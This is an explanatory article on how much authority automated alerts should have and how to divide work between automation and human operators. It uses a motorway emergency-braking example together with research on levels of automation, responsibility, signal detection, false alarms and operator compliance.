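# How much authority to give automated alerts, and how to divide work between automation and human operators

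## What it means to give an alert authority

An automated alert is a signal from a machine that a hazard or an abnormal state is present or expected. Aircraft, cars, power stations, hospital wards and computer networks depend on these signals, which people who work in plants and hospitals usually call alarms. Whoever installs an alert decides how much authority to give it. Authority here means what a person or a machine may decide or do without anyone else's consent. Some alerts only provide information, while others come with a recommendation, start an action that a person can still stop, or trigger an action immediately.

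*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) builds a probability model around a simple driving case. This version of the case uses invented numbers. Two cars travel along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), 45 metres apart. The first brakes hard, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. The driver behind has turned to look at a child in the back seat. If she never brakes, the cars collide about 3.4 seconds after the first one began to slow. To stop in time with equally good brakes, she has to start braking within 1.5 seconds, because each second of delay uses up 30 metres of the gap. The radar and software in her car need half a second to establish that the car ahead is braking hard and that she is not, which leaves one second before braking must begin.

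A car could warn its driver by lighting a lamp on the dashboard, sounding a chime, or showing the word "brake" on the windscreen. It could also brake lightly and leave the rest to the driver, brake fully unless the driver presses the accelerator, or brake fully whatever the driver does. Engineers arrange such options on scales called levels of automation. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) lists nine steps, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human.

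How much authority an alert is given affects the outcome. Suppose a chime sounds half a second after the car ahead starts to slow, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to look up, understand and press the pedal. Her car starts to slow two seconds after the car ahead did, and hits it at roughly half her original speed. If her car had instead braked fully and automatically when the chime sounded, it would have stopped 30 metres short of the car ahead.

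### Detectors and their errors

The detector is the sensors and software that classify measurements as "hazard" or "no hazard". It can make two kinds of error: a miss, when it gives no alert for a hazard, and a false alarm, when it gives an alert with no hazard present. A false alarm can occur when the radar picks up a metal sign over the road and the software classifies it as a slowing car.

The braking detector must determine whether the road situation requires emergency braking and whether the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan consider errors in each separately. If the software is right about the road but fails to register that the driver is already braking, the automatic brakes add to hers, and the car may slow harder than she expected. They think this error is rare because a modern car's electronics already register the brake pedal. An error about the road is more serious,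 because emergency braking on a clear motorway risks a collision from behind.

Aviation has a narrower idea of what counts as an alert. *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents* (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019), a study for NASA, includes only changes in the cockpit that designers intend to attract attention, such as a sound, a voice, a light or a new message. A pointer that drifts into the red part of a dial does not qualify, because the red part is always visible. American regulations sort cockpit alerts into three classes. A warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. These classes rank alerts by urgency, not authority, so even the most urgent warning may leave every action to the pilots.

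### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Ordinary speech runs these four words together, and much of the argument about alerts depends on keeping them apart.

Ability is having what it takes, including skill and resources such as tools and time, to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Authority is permission to act. Control is steering events in the direction one wants. A person can have both ability and authority without having control, because they still have to act. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome, whether or not one had the authority or ability to change it.

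*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a paper about keeping people answerable for AI systems, adopts a rule that Flemisch and colleagues worked out for human-machine systems in general. Ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility, so nobody should have permission to do what they are unable to do, or answer for what they had no permission to do. The rule is a norm for designers, not an empirical finding, and applying it takes judgement because ability and authority have no common unit. The paper adds that a machine can have ability and authority but only humans can carry responsibility, so the machine's engineers, designers, users and managers answer for what it does.

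The braking example easily breaks the rule. If the car can only sound a chime, the driver has complete authority, because nothing overrules her use of the brake pedal. She has no control, because she is looking at the back seat. She also lacks the ability to respond in time, because she has one second after the chime and needs a second and a half. She may still be the first person whom the police and insurers hold to account. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use nearly the same case, in which a car waits until the last second to alert its driver. This limits her ability to steer to safety, and final authority without that ability does not put her in a position to meet her responsibility. Inagaki and Sheridan write that when time was extremely short, it may be unwise to hold a person responsible for safety just because she had been given full authority.

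If the car instead has full authority to brake, a lorry could hit it from behind when it brakes for the metal sign. In that case the car would have both the authority and the control, and the driver would have neither. Somebody must still answer for the collision, and under the rule it ought to be the people who gave the detector that authority.

Two works on measuring a person's share in an outcome extend this point beyond cars. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes two ways an operator can have responsibility without much influence. An organisation may give the operator a role without enough authority to influence the process, which is known as a responsibility-authority double bind. Or the operator may have authority to override any of the system's decisions, but doing so hardly changes the likely outcome because the automation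 or the environment has already largely determined it. The second case is harder to spot because the operator is formally in charge. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a control room where a strict procedure, based only on automatic indications, dictates what the operator does. The model puts her causal responsibility at zero because she contributes nothing of her own, but the law may still treat her as fully responsible.

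### The person as supervisor

Operators end up in this position because automation leaves them with work that engineers call supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, derives the term from the way a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information, while a computer senses the process and corrects it continuously by itself. A looser sense also covers computers that only condense data into displays, or that turn an operator's command into detailed instructions without checking the result.

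A driver using adaptive cruise control is a supervisor in the strict sense because she sets a speed and a following distance, and the car works the throttle. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it with small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened. Intervening can be as simple as a lift attendant pressing "door open" for a passenger who is stepping in. In extreme conditions at a nuclear power station, the electronics rather than the operators trigger the main safety systems, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

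Supervisors need alerts because they cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, largely automated system. An alert is supposed to move a person from monitoring to intervening, a process that Mumaw and colleagues break into five steps. The crew must orient to the change, understand what it is, identify the right actions, prioritize them, and execute them in time. Mumaw and colleagues examined 28 airline accidents and serious incidents in which pilots had lost track of the aircraft's speed, energy or attitude, and found that the sequence broke down in all of them. The most common breakdown was at the first step, where 20 of the 28 crews never oriented to the hazard.

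That figure combines two kinds of event. In some, the aircraft gave no alert or gave one too late to be useful. In others, an alert lasted more than five seconds and the pilot flying showed no sign of noticing it. Giving the existing alert more authority could help only where the hazard was detected in time. The researchers also chose events that had already gone badly, so the count shows where alerts failed but not how often they succeed.

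### Too little authority and too much

An under-empowered alert has too little authority to prevent the harm it detects, given how people respond to it. For example, a gas detector in a school boiler room might be quick and accurate but only light a lamp in the caretaker's office. If the caretaker spends most of the day elsewhere in the building and the detector isn't connected to the gas valve, better sensors would not improve the alert.

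An over-empowered alert has more authority than its accuracy, or people's ability to correct it, can justify. For example, a hospital's security software might cut any server off the network when the traffic looks like data theft. One night it mistakes a large backup for theft and disconnects the server that holds the prescriptions, and nobody on the night shift has permission to reconnect it. If the software had only sent a message, the false alarm would have been a nuisance. It endangers patients because the software can disconnect the server and the staff on duty can't reverse that.

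The first kind of failure has a long record in aviation. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported a talk by Don Bateman, chief engineer for flight safety avionics at Honeywell, on research into systems that would recover an aircraft automatically. The research was motivated partly by accidents in which the crew hesitated too long after a warning, ignored it or responded wrongly. Bateman was giving his personal views, and such accidents cannot show that automatic recovery would have done better. He expected that the systems would probably have to work reliably on millions of flights to convince airlines and crews of their value.

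An alert that people may always ignore fails whenever they are late, distracted or mistaken, but a machine that acts alone can cause the accident it was there to prevent. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that a machine that was never wrong could almost obviously be allowed to act, because people do not always heed warnings and need time to interpret the ones they do heed. Real detectors, however, make errors. A detector that waits longer can gather more data and raise fewer false alarms, but it leaves the person less time to use the warning. In the motorway example, another quarter of a second of checking would take a quarter of the driver's remaining time.

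Automatic braking could wait that long because it doesn't need the time a person in the back seat needs to look up. The car could even sound the chime first and brake only at the last moment that still avoids a collision. Sheridan asks how long automation should wait before it seizes control in such cases, and whether designers can define the cases well enough to decide. He also doesn't consider an off switch an easy solution, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much more than the designers expected.

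### The decisions, in order

Sheridan wants system developers to have a policy with clear guidelines for allocating authority and responsibility. Someone designing a new alert or reviewing an existing one can work towards such a policy by making the decisions in the following order, since the early decisions narrow the options for later ones.

1. Decide who does what. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, defines function allocation as the design decision about which functions humans perform and which machines perform. For the car this means noticing the hazard, judging it, choosing a response and braking, each taken separately.
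2. Estimate how often the alert is right, how often it misses, and what people do when they hear it. The time between detection and harm belongs here too.
3. Choose between warning the person and having the machine act, and compare the harm from a late or absent response with the harm from a wrong action.
4. Settle whether a human must have the last word, including in situations where no human could use it in time.
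5. If the machine may act, work out how a person can stop or reverse it, and what happens when the two pull in opposite directions.
6. If a person must act, name the person and the response. The school's gas detector fails at this point.
7. Decide whether the alert's authority stays fixed or changes with the situation, for instance when the driver is drowsy or when rain degrades the radar.
8. Check the whole arrangement against the rule about ability, authority and responsibility. For everyone who will have to answer for an accident, ask what they were allowed to do about it and whether they could have done it in the time they had.

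## Describing who does what, from detecting to acting

Function allocation is the first decision about an alert, and designers have argued about how to do it since the 1950s. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces every method back to two questions: whether safety requires complete automation, and whether complete automation is achievable. The answer to both is yes for very few systems, so people and machines usually have to share the work.

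### Leftovers, costs and comparisons

The simplest strategy is to automate every function that engineers know how to automate and leave people the rest. In the motorway car, the radar would measure the gap, the software would assess it and the brakes would stop the car. The driver would do the rest, such as spotting hazards that the radar misses and noticing when it has mistaken a metal sign for a car. An idle driver would find both hard to do well. Inagaki, who takes the traditional strategies from a classification by Rouse, adds that operators may not know whether a given function is their responsibility or the automation's.

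Another strategy is to assign a function to a person if automating it would cost more than employing someone to do it. The school's gas detector could have come about this way, because a motorised gas valve costs money and the caretaker is already on the payroll. This comparison doesn't account for the hours the caretaker spends in other parts of the building.

Designers can also compare people with machines and give each function to the better performer. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the best-known list of such comparisons in 1951. According to the list, people are better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information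 briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Engineers call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

For the motorway car, the list assigns hard, fast braking to the machine and telling a sign from a car to the person, but the person is looking at the back seat. Inagaki points out that people may not outperform machines every time, even at tasks they are usually better at, because they tire and struggle under time pressure. This is one reason some designers let the allocation change while the system is running.

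To use the comparison properly, a designer also needs data that hardly anyone has on how well people and machines perform each function under the conditions of the new system. Price wrote in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), think he has been proved right.

In 1963, Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, takes from him the advice to drop the comparison but keep the facts about what each does best, because the two are complementary. A complementary design for the car would start from what the driver and the brakes can achieve together. The driver reads the traffic several cars ahead and keeps a sensible distance, which prevents many emergencies, and the brakes cover the moments when she can't react in time. *Automation*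 (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, similarly tells designers to work from the explicit goals of the system and not from a comparison of automated with manual systems.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods argued that automation changes the work instead of replacing part of it. All three strategies instead treat the work as a fixed quantity, so that automating one part leaves the other parts as they were. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had made much the same point in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), and added that automation can impose new demands for coordination. For example, a driver whose car can brake by itself has to know whether the system is on and what it can't detect. She may also look away from the road for longer than she used to.

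### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank proposed the first well-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan later simplified the wording, and both Inagaki and the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, reproduce that version. In paraphrase, the levels are:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
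2. It offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set down to a few.
4. It suggests one action.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it.
10. It selects and carries out everything, ignoring the human.

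The human has some say in the decision up to level 6 and none from level 7 onwards. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human learns afterwards.

Two neighbouring levels can have opposite results when the operator doesn't respond in time. The driver on the motorway needs 1.5 seconds to react and has one second. At level 5 the car brakes only if she approves, so it hits the car in front, much as it would with a chime. At level 6 the car brakes unless she vetoes it, so it stops, provided that the veto period ends within the second.

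The National Research Council sees no single right level. It suggests most people would accept a high level for a washing machine and a very low one for a baby-sitting robot, and pilots select whatever level suits the manoeuvre. The Council also separates two properties that the scale combines. Autonomy is how much a machine does without further instructions once switched on. Authority, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, is the power to do things that the human can't override. Adaptive cruise control has plenty of autonomy but little authority, because it can run for an hour and the driver can cancel it with a touch of the brake. Emergency braking that the driver can't cancel has complete authority, but only for the few seconds it operates.

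### Four stages

A single automation level for a whole system doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

Inagaki illustrates the stages with cockpit alerts. Acquiring information includes filtering it. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may hold back the fire bell until it has climbed to 400 feet, for example, or until 25 seconds after it reached take-off decision speed. In the analysis stage, the enhanced ground proximity warning system combines the aircraft's position, height and flight path with a terrain database to work out whether it is heading for high ground. The collision avoidance system TCAS also selects an action. It gives the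 pilots an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb", which they should start to follow within five seconds, but it cannot move the controls.

An accident near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how much can depend on the last stage, acting. When the ground proximity warning sounded in a Boeing 757, the pilots immediately began to climb, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier for a descent. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have escaped if a mechanism had retracted the speed brakes automatically when the pilots applied maximum thrust. He can hardly imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust at the same time. Such a mechanism would have automated one small part of the action and left the decision to climb with the pilots.

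The table sets out several versions of the braking alert by stage, with the nearest of the ten levels.

| Design | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | 1 |
| Chime | Car | Car | Driver | Driver | 1 |
| The word "brake" on the windscreen | Car | Car | Car suggests, driver decides | Driver | 4 |
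| Full braking once the driver touches the pedal | Car | Car | Car suggests, driver approves | Car | 5 |
| Full braking unless the driver presses the accelerator within half a second | Car | Car | Car, subject to veto | Car | 6 |
| Full braking whatever the driver does, then a message | Car | Car | Car | Car | 7 |
| Light braking, with the rest left to the driver | Car | Car | Car and driver | Car and driver | None fits |

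The chime is fully automated in the first two stages and not at all in the last two. On the ten-level scale, it gets the same number as no assistance because the scale is about choosing and executing actions, and the chime proposes none. People could therefore correctly describe this alert as either highly automated or manual.

Light braking has no level on the scale because the driver and the car act together. Inagaki calls this sharing of control, and his other examples are power steering and lane-keeping support. The scale also has no level for a driver who presses the accelerator after the brakes have come on, since level 6 allows a veto only before the action starts. Experts can also disagree about a rating. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 for carrying out the action, although the pilots do all the flying, and another engineer might just as well rate it level 1.

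### Performance when automation works and when it fails

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends a finding that three of them had published in 2014. They found that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload as long as the automation works, but leaves people worse off when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

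The 2014 work was a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two versions of a system that differed in how automated they were. "More automated" meant a higher level within a stage, automation of a later stage, or both. The researchers ranked the versions by automation and then by results, with ties where a difference was not statistically significant. They correlated the two rankings within each experiment, on a scale from −1 to +1, and averaged the correlations. They used ranks because few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the averages show how consistently results improved or worsened with more automation, but not by how much.

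Routine performance improved with more automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 over 16 experiments. When the automation failed completely and people had to take the task back, performance got worse with more automation (−0.34 over nine experiments). People's ratings of their workload fell with more automation (−0.24 over 12 experiments), and so did their situation awareness, or grasp of what the system is doing (−0.29 over 11). The averages for workload and situation awareness are weak, and individual experiments found effects in both directions.

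The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. There the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and the same three researchers ran both. If it holds, an alert that recommends an action, such as the word "brake", would make recovery harder than a chime would, even if the system cannot apply the brakes itself.

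The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the gains came without drawbacks, and it cast doubt on simple rules such as "medium is best". It recommended keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern. This makes it hard to meet the FAA standard's requirement that designers automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness.

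Automating an action can make it harder for people to take over when the automation fails, and how much this matters depends on the alert. In a one-second emergency, a driver has no time to take over anyway, so the designer loses little by automating the action. Control room operators may have to run the process by hand for hours after a failure, so the same difficulty could be serious for them.

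### Whether levels predict anything

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results carry over to complex workplaces. They have studied nuclear control rooms for two decades, and their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists simulator experiments going back to 1997. They looked separately at the four experiments with other participants. Airline pilots in a full simulator performed better with more automation, while military personnel planning routes for unmanned aircraft performed worse. The other two, one with air traffic controllers and one with military personnel, showed no effect.

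*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment by the same researchers. Licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power station, with computerised procedures for testing the pressure relief system. The researchers compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. More automation had no measurable effect on task performance or workload, and situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

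Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close, so the fault was in the plant and the computerised procedures kept working. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure. It measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did show the predicted trend, with more signs of being out of the loop as automation increased.

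The first objection is a strong reason not to treat the experiment as a test of recovery from failed automation. But the experiment is still relevant to alerts that work, because people install alerts to catch faults in the plant while the automation is working. For alerts that fail, Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect occurs in real workplaces. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also tested people in a complex control environment. Workload fell as automation rose, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Balfe and colleagues thought that a middle level could deliver much of the benefit at lower cost.

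Kaber opened the wider argument with a position paper in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he notes three conceptual criticisms of the levels: some should never be used, they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they don't address the right design question. The table above supports the criticism about responsibility, because it shows who selects the action in each design but not who should be held responsible for a collision.

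Kaber would still keep the levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that experiments have given inconsistent results, but he finds the levels convenient, sees no better replacement, and wants researchers to develop more detailed ones. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends the approach and argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning think the concepts are at fault, in which case more detail won't help. They also reject the idea that researchers must keep a theory until someone finds a better one.

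Some of their evidence comes from people who tried to use levels at work. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. After some experience, they dropped the ranking because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

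Kaber had cited cars as a success because the engineering body SAE adopted six levels of driving automation. However, the 2016 edition of SAE's levels leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. The motorway car could therefore brake to a standstill on its own, overruling the driver, without that ability counting towards its level.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and other colleagues complained that every existing approach to dividing work between people and machines relied on levels. The later *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, 2018) recommends coactive design instead, which starts from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part. For the braking alert, the car needs data on whether the driver has seen the hazard, and the driver needs to know whether the car has detected it.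 A designer who works through those needs might add a camera that tracks the driver's gaze, or a symbol showing which vehicle the radar is following, without changing the alert's level.

Designers can still use the stages and levels to write down quickly who does what and to notice gaps, such as an alert that nobody is assigned to act on. But there is too little evidence to pick a level from the scale and predict how experienced operators will perform with it.

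### The state of allocation methods

Despite these doubts, levels of automation still dominate the literature that nuclear regulators draw on. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed what had changed since 1983, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the research behind its allocation guidance. They screened 8,729 titles from three databases and kept 123 sources, of which 112 discuss levels of automation.

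About 39% of the sources use purely qualitative methods, which describe possible arrangements and typically rely on expert judgement. About 24% use quantitative methods, which often involve simulation and measure how people perform. Another 27% mix the two, and 10% don't specify a method. The quantitative methods are not significantly newer than the others.

The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The team oddly discarded all results for any search term that returned more than 1,000 items, which apparently ruled out "function allocation" and "levels of automation" themselves. They then found 44 more sources in the reference lists of the papers they had kept. They also left out research on driving because they considered it too different from running a nuclear plant.

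Few of the sources mention the Fitts list, but Dickerson and colleagues see its influence in most of them. The usual advice is to give machines the lower stages, such as detection, and to leave decisions to people because they have better judgement. This advice still assigns work by comparing the strengths of people and machines, as Fitts did in 1951, but it gives detection to machines, whereas Fitts listed detecting faint signals as a human strength.

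Most of the literature recommends levels 5 and 6, but a count of recommendations is weaker evidence than a test. The 2014 meta-analysis does not support a medium level as a general rule, and on the motorway, level 5 would cause the collision. Dickerson and colleagues also describe level 6 more loosely than the original scale does, saying that the automation acts, informs the operator and allows time to intervene.

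New reactor designs can provide a safety function without relying on a person or a machine that has to be switched on, an option the Fitts list did not include. Some safety comes from the physics of the reactor. In large water-cooled reactors, for instance, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, which prevents a runaway and gives operators time to deal with the cause. Other designs use engineered passive features that work by gravity, pressure differences or the natural circulation of water.

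Dickerson and colleagues illustrate this division of work with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, the vessel where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water into steam. The protection system shuts down the reactor automatically, or the operator does if the system fails to. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator, closing its steam valves and redirecting the emergency water supply to the other generators. Automation could take over some of those steps. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries cooling water over the fuel without anyone having to control it.

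Passive cooling can reduce how much authority an alert needs. If water keeps the core cool by itself, an alert about the damaged generator can inform the operator, who then has time to consider a response. An older design might have needed an automatic action. People can still disable a passive feature long before an emergency, for example by leaving a bypass valve closed after maintenance or reinstalling a part incorrectly, so the plant needs a way to show operators when the cooling they are counting on is unavailable.

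In a draft rule introduced in October 2024, the Commission asks applicants to show how they allocate safety functions among people, automation, passive features and the inherent properties of the reactor. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are inadequate for this because they treat the four as separate categories. They suggest listing every action safety requires before assuming who or what will perform it, and tracing how a mistake in design or maintenance could spread through the rest of the system.

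## Estimating how often an alert is right and how operators will respond

The second decision about an alert depends on how often it will be right and what people will do when they hear it. These estimates are related because people respond less to an alert that has often been wrong. Engineers usually start with signal detection theory, which describes how a detector or a person distinguishes hazards from harmless events using imperfect evidence.

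### Sensitivity and threshold

The software in the motorway car combines radar measurements into a score, which is higher the more the situation looks like an emergency. Because the measurements are noisy, two equally dangerous encounters can get different scores. A graph of many scores would show two humps, one for safe encounters and one further to the right for dangerous ones. Where the humps overlap, the score alone isn't enough to tell whether an encounter is safe or dangerous.

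Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the humps, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is the score above which the alert sounds. Together they fix the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous encounters that set off the alert, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe encounters that do. If both humps are normal curves of equal width, then

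d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve.

Suppose the car gives an alert in 95% of dangerous encounters and 0.1% of safe ones. The z values are 1.64 and −3.09, so the sensitivity, d′, is about 4.7. An engineer can cut false alarms a hundredfold by raising the threshold until only one safe encounter in 100,000 sets off the alert, but the car then misses 32% of dangerous encounters instead of 5%. As long as the sensitivity stays the same, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

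To cut the false alarms while keeping the 95% hit rate, the engineer would have to raise d′ to about 5.9. A better radar, an added camera, or a longer wait before the alert might achieve this.

### Base rates and predictive value

When a driver hears a warning chime, the probability that it is right is called its predictive value. This depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all encounters that are dangerous.

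Call the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate b. Out of N encounters, bN are dangerous and produce HbN correct alerts. The other (1 − b)N are safe and produce F(1 − b)N false alarms. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives

predictive value = Hb / (Hb + F(1 − b))

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that most alarms can be false even when the detector has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate.

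An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect is. It leaves out encounters in which the driver is already braking, because she doesn't need the alert then. Of the remaining encounters, one in 100,000 is dangerous. The table compares two detectors over 10 million of these encounters. The detectors differ only in their false-alarm rate.

| | False-alarm rate 0.001 | False-alarm rate 0.00001 |
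|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 95 |
| Misses | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Predictive value | about 0.9% | about 49% |

The first detector gives a false alarm in only one of every 1,000 safe encounters, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. Raising its hit rate to 100% would raise its predictive value to only 1%. For a rare hazard, predictive value depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. As a rule of thumb, half the alerts are right when the false-alarm rate roughly equals the base rate.

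The second detector has a higher sensitivity, 5.9. If the engineer only raised the threshold on the old detector, the predictive value would be about 40%, but there would be 32 misses instead of five.

The absence of an alert is much more reliable than an alert. When the first detector gives no alert, the chance that the encounter is dangerous falls from one in 100,000 to about one in two million.

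"False-alarm rate" can mean either the share of safe occasions that set off an alert or the share of alerts that are false. For the first detector, these figures are 0.1% and 99.1%, so anyone comparing products should check which one a supplier means.

The predictive value an alert needs depends on what the alert does. A driver might tolerate many unnecessary chimes but not many unnecessary emergency stops.

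### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Meyer distinguished two ways in which people depend on an alert. Compliance means acting when the alert sounds, and reliance means not acting or checking while it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, while misses tend to reduce reliance. For example, a driver whose car once failed to warn of a braking lorry may watch the road more closely afterwards and have less attention for anything else.

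In laboratory tasks, people often respond to a share of alerts that roughly matches the share that are correct (the predictive value). Others respond to nearly all alerts or nearly none. In one experiment, the share of participants who responded to nearly every alert rose from 8% to 90% as the predictive value rose from 50% to 90%. Ignoring nearly all alerts became much more common when the predictive value was below 40%.

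Responding to alerts at a rate equal to their predictive value works badly for people who can't check individual alerts. If 60% of alerts are right and an operator responds to a random 60% of them, she does the right thing 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). She would be right 60% of the time if she responded to every alert.

People can also depend on a detector too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites research in which people sometimes kept following detectors that classified fewer than about 75% of events correctly, when they would have done better to ignore them.

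Wickens and Colcombe tested what happens when designers accept more false alarms in order to have fewer misses. They ran two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, which stood in for flying the aircraft, while a traffic display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. About half were going to pass within three miles, which counted as a conflict, and the pilots had to click on those. When the software detected a conflict, either the border of the display turned red or a voice said "conflict".

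The software classified about 75% of the aircraft correctly in both experiments. In the first, it made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert threshold, which produced four misses and 16 false alarms. They expected the pilots to respond more slowly to alerts but to fly better, because with fewer misses the pilots would not need to watch the traffic display when there was no alert.

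The pilots flew better in the second experiment, with about 11% less tracking error. They also became far more accurate at telling conflicts from other traffic. Their d′ rose from 1.9 to 3.4, although the software's had hardly changed. Wickens and Colcombe cannot fully explain such a large gain, but they suggest that pilots who responded later saw more of each conflict develop.

The evidence for a cry-wolf effect was weak. According to the paper's abstract, compliance fell as false alarms increased, but the average response times in the two experiments, 8.9 and 9.5 seconds, did not differ significantly. The pilots were slower with the lower threshold only in some conditions, such as when the joystick task was easy. Wickens and Colcombe measured compliance separately, by how quickly pilots responded to correct alerts, and on that measure compliance with the ordinary alert increased.

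They conclude that designers have reason to accept more false alarms to avoid misses, but only up to a point. About 70% of the alerts were correct even with the lower threshold. In real systems with rare hazards, the share can be well under half, and the cry-wolf effect might then be much stronger.

In the first experiment, pilots identified conflicts more accurately with the voice alert than with the red border. In the second, where alerts were more frequent, the voice alert seemed to disrupt their flying slightly, though this result was only marginally significant.

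### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work with alerts that are often false, so their records can be used to test the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed aircraft tracks around 495 of these alerts in the United States, looking for changes of course that would show a controller had responded.

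In one study of air traffic control alerts, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The study concluded that the alert did not need substantial changes, although it could do more to help with conflicts that are hard to visualise.

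*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by most of the same researchers, gives slightly different totals of 497 alerts at five facilities, 47% of them false. It probably describes the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also reports that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close.

These results are reassuring for controllers, but they may not carry over to other alerts. A controller is already watching the aircraft and can judge most conflicts without the alert, unlike the driver who has turned to the back seat. The alerts were also right more than half the time, compared with only 0.9% in the first braking example. With only five facilities to compare, other differences between them could also have hidden a modest effect.

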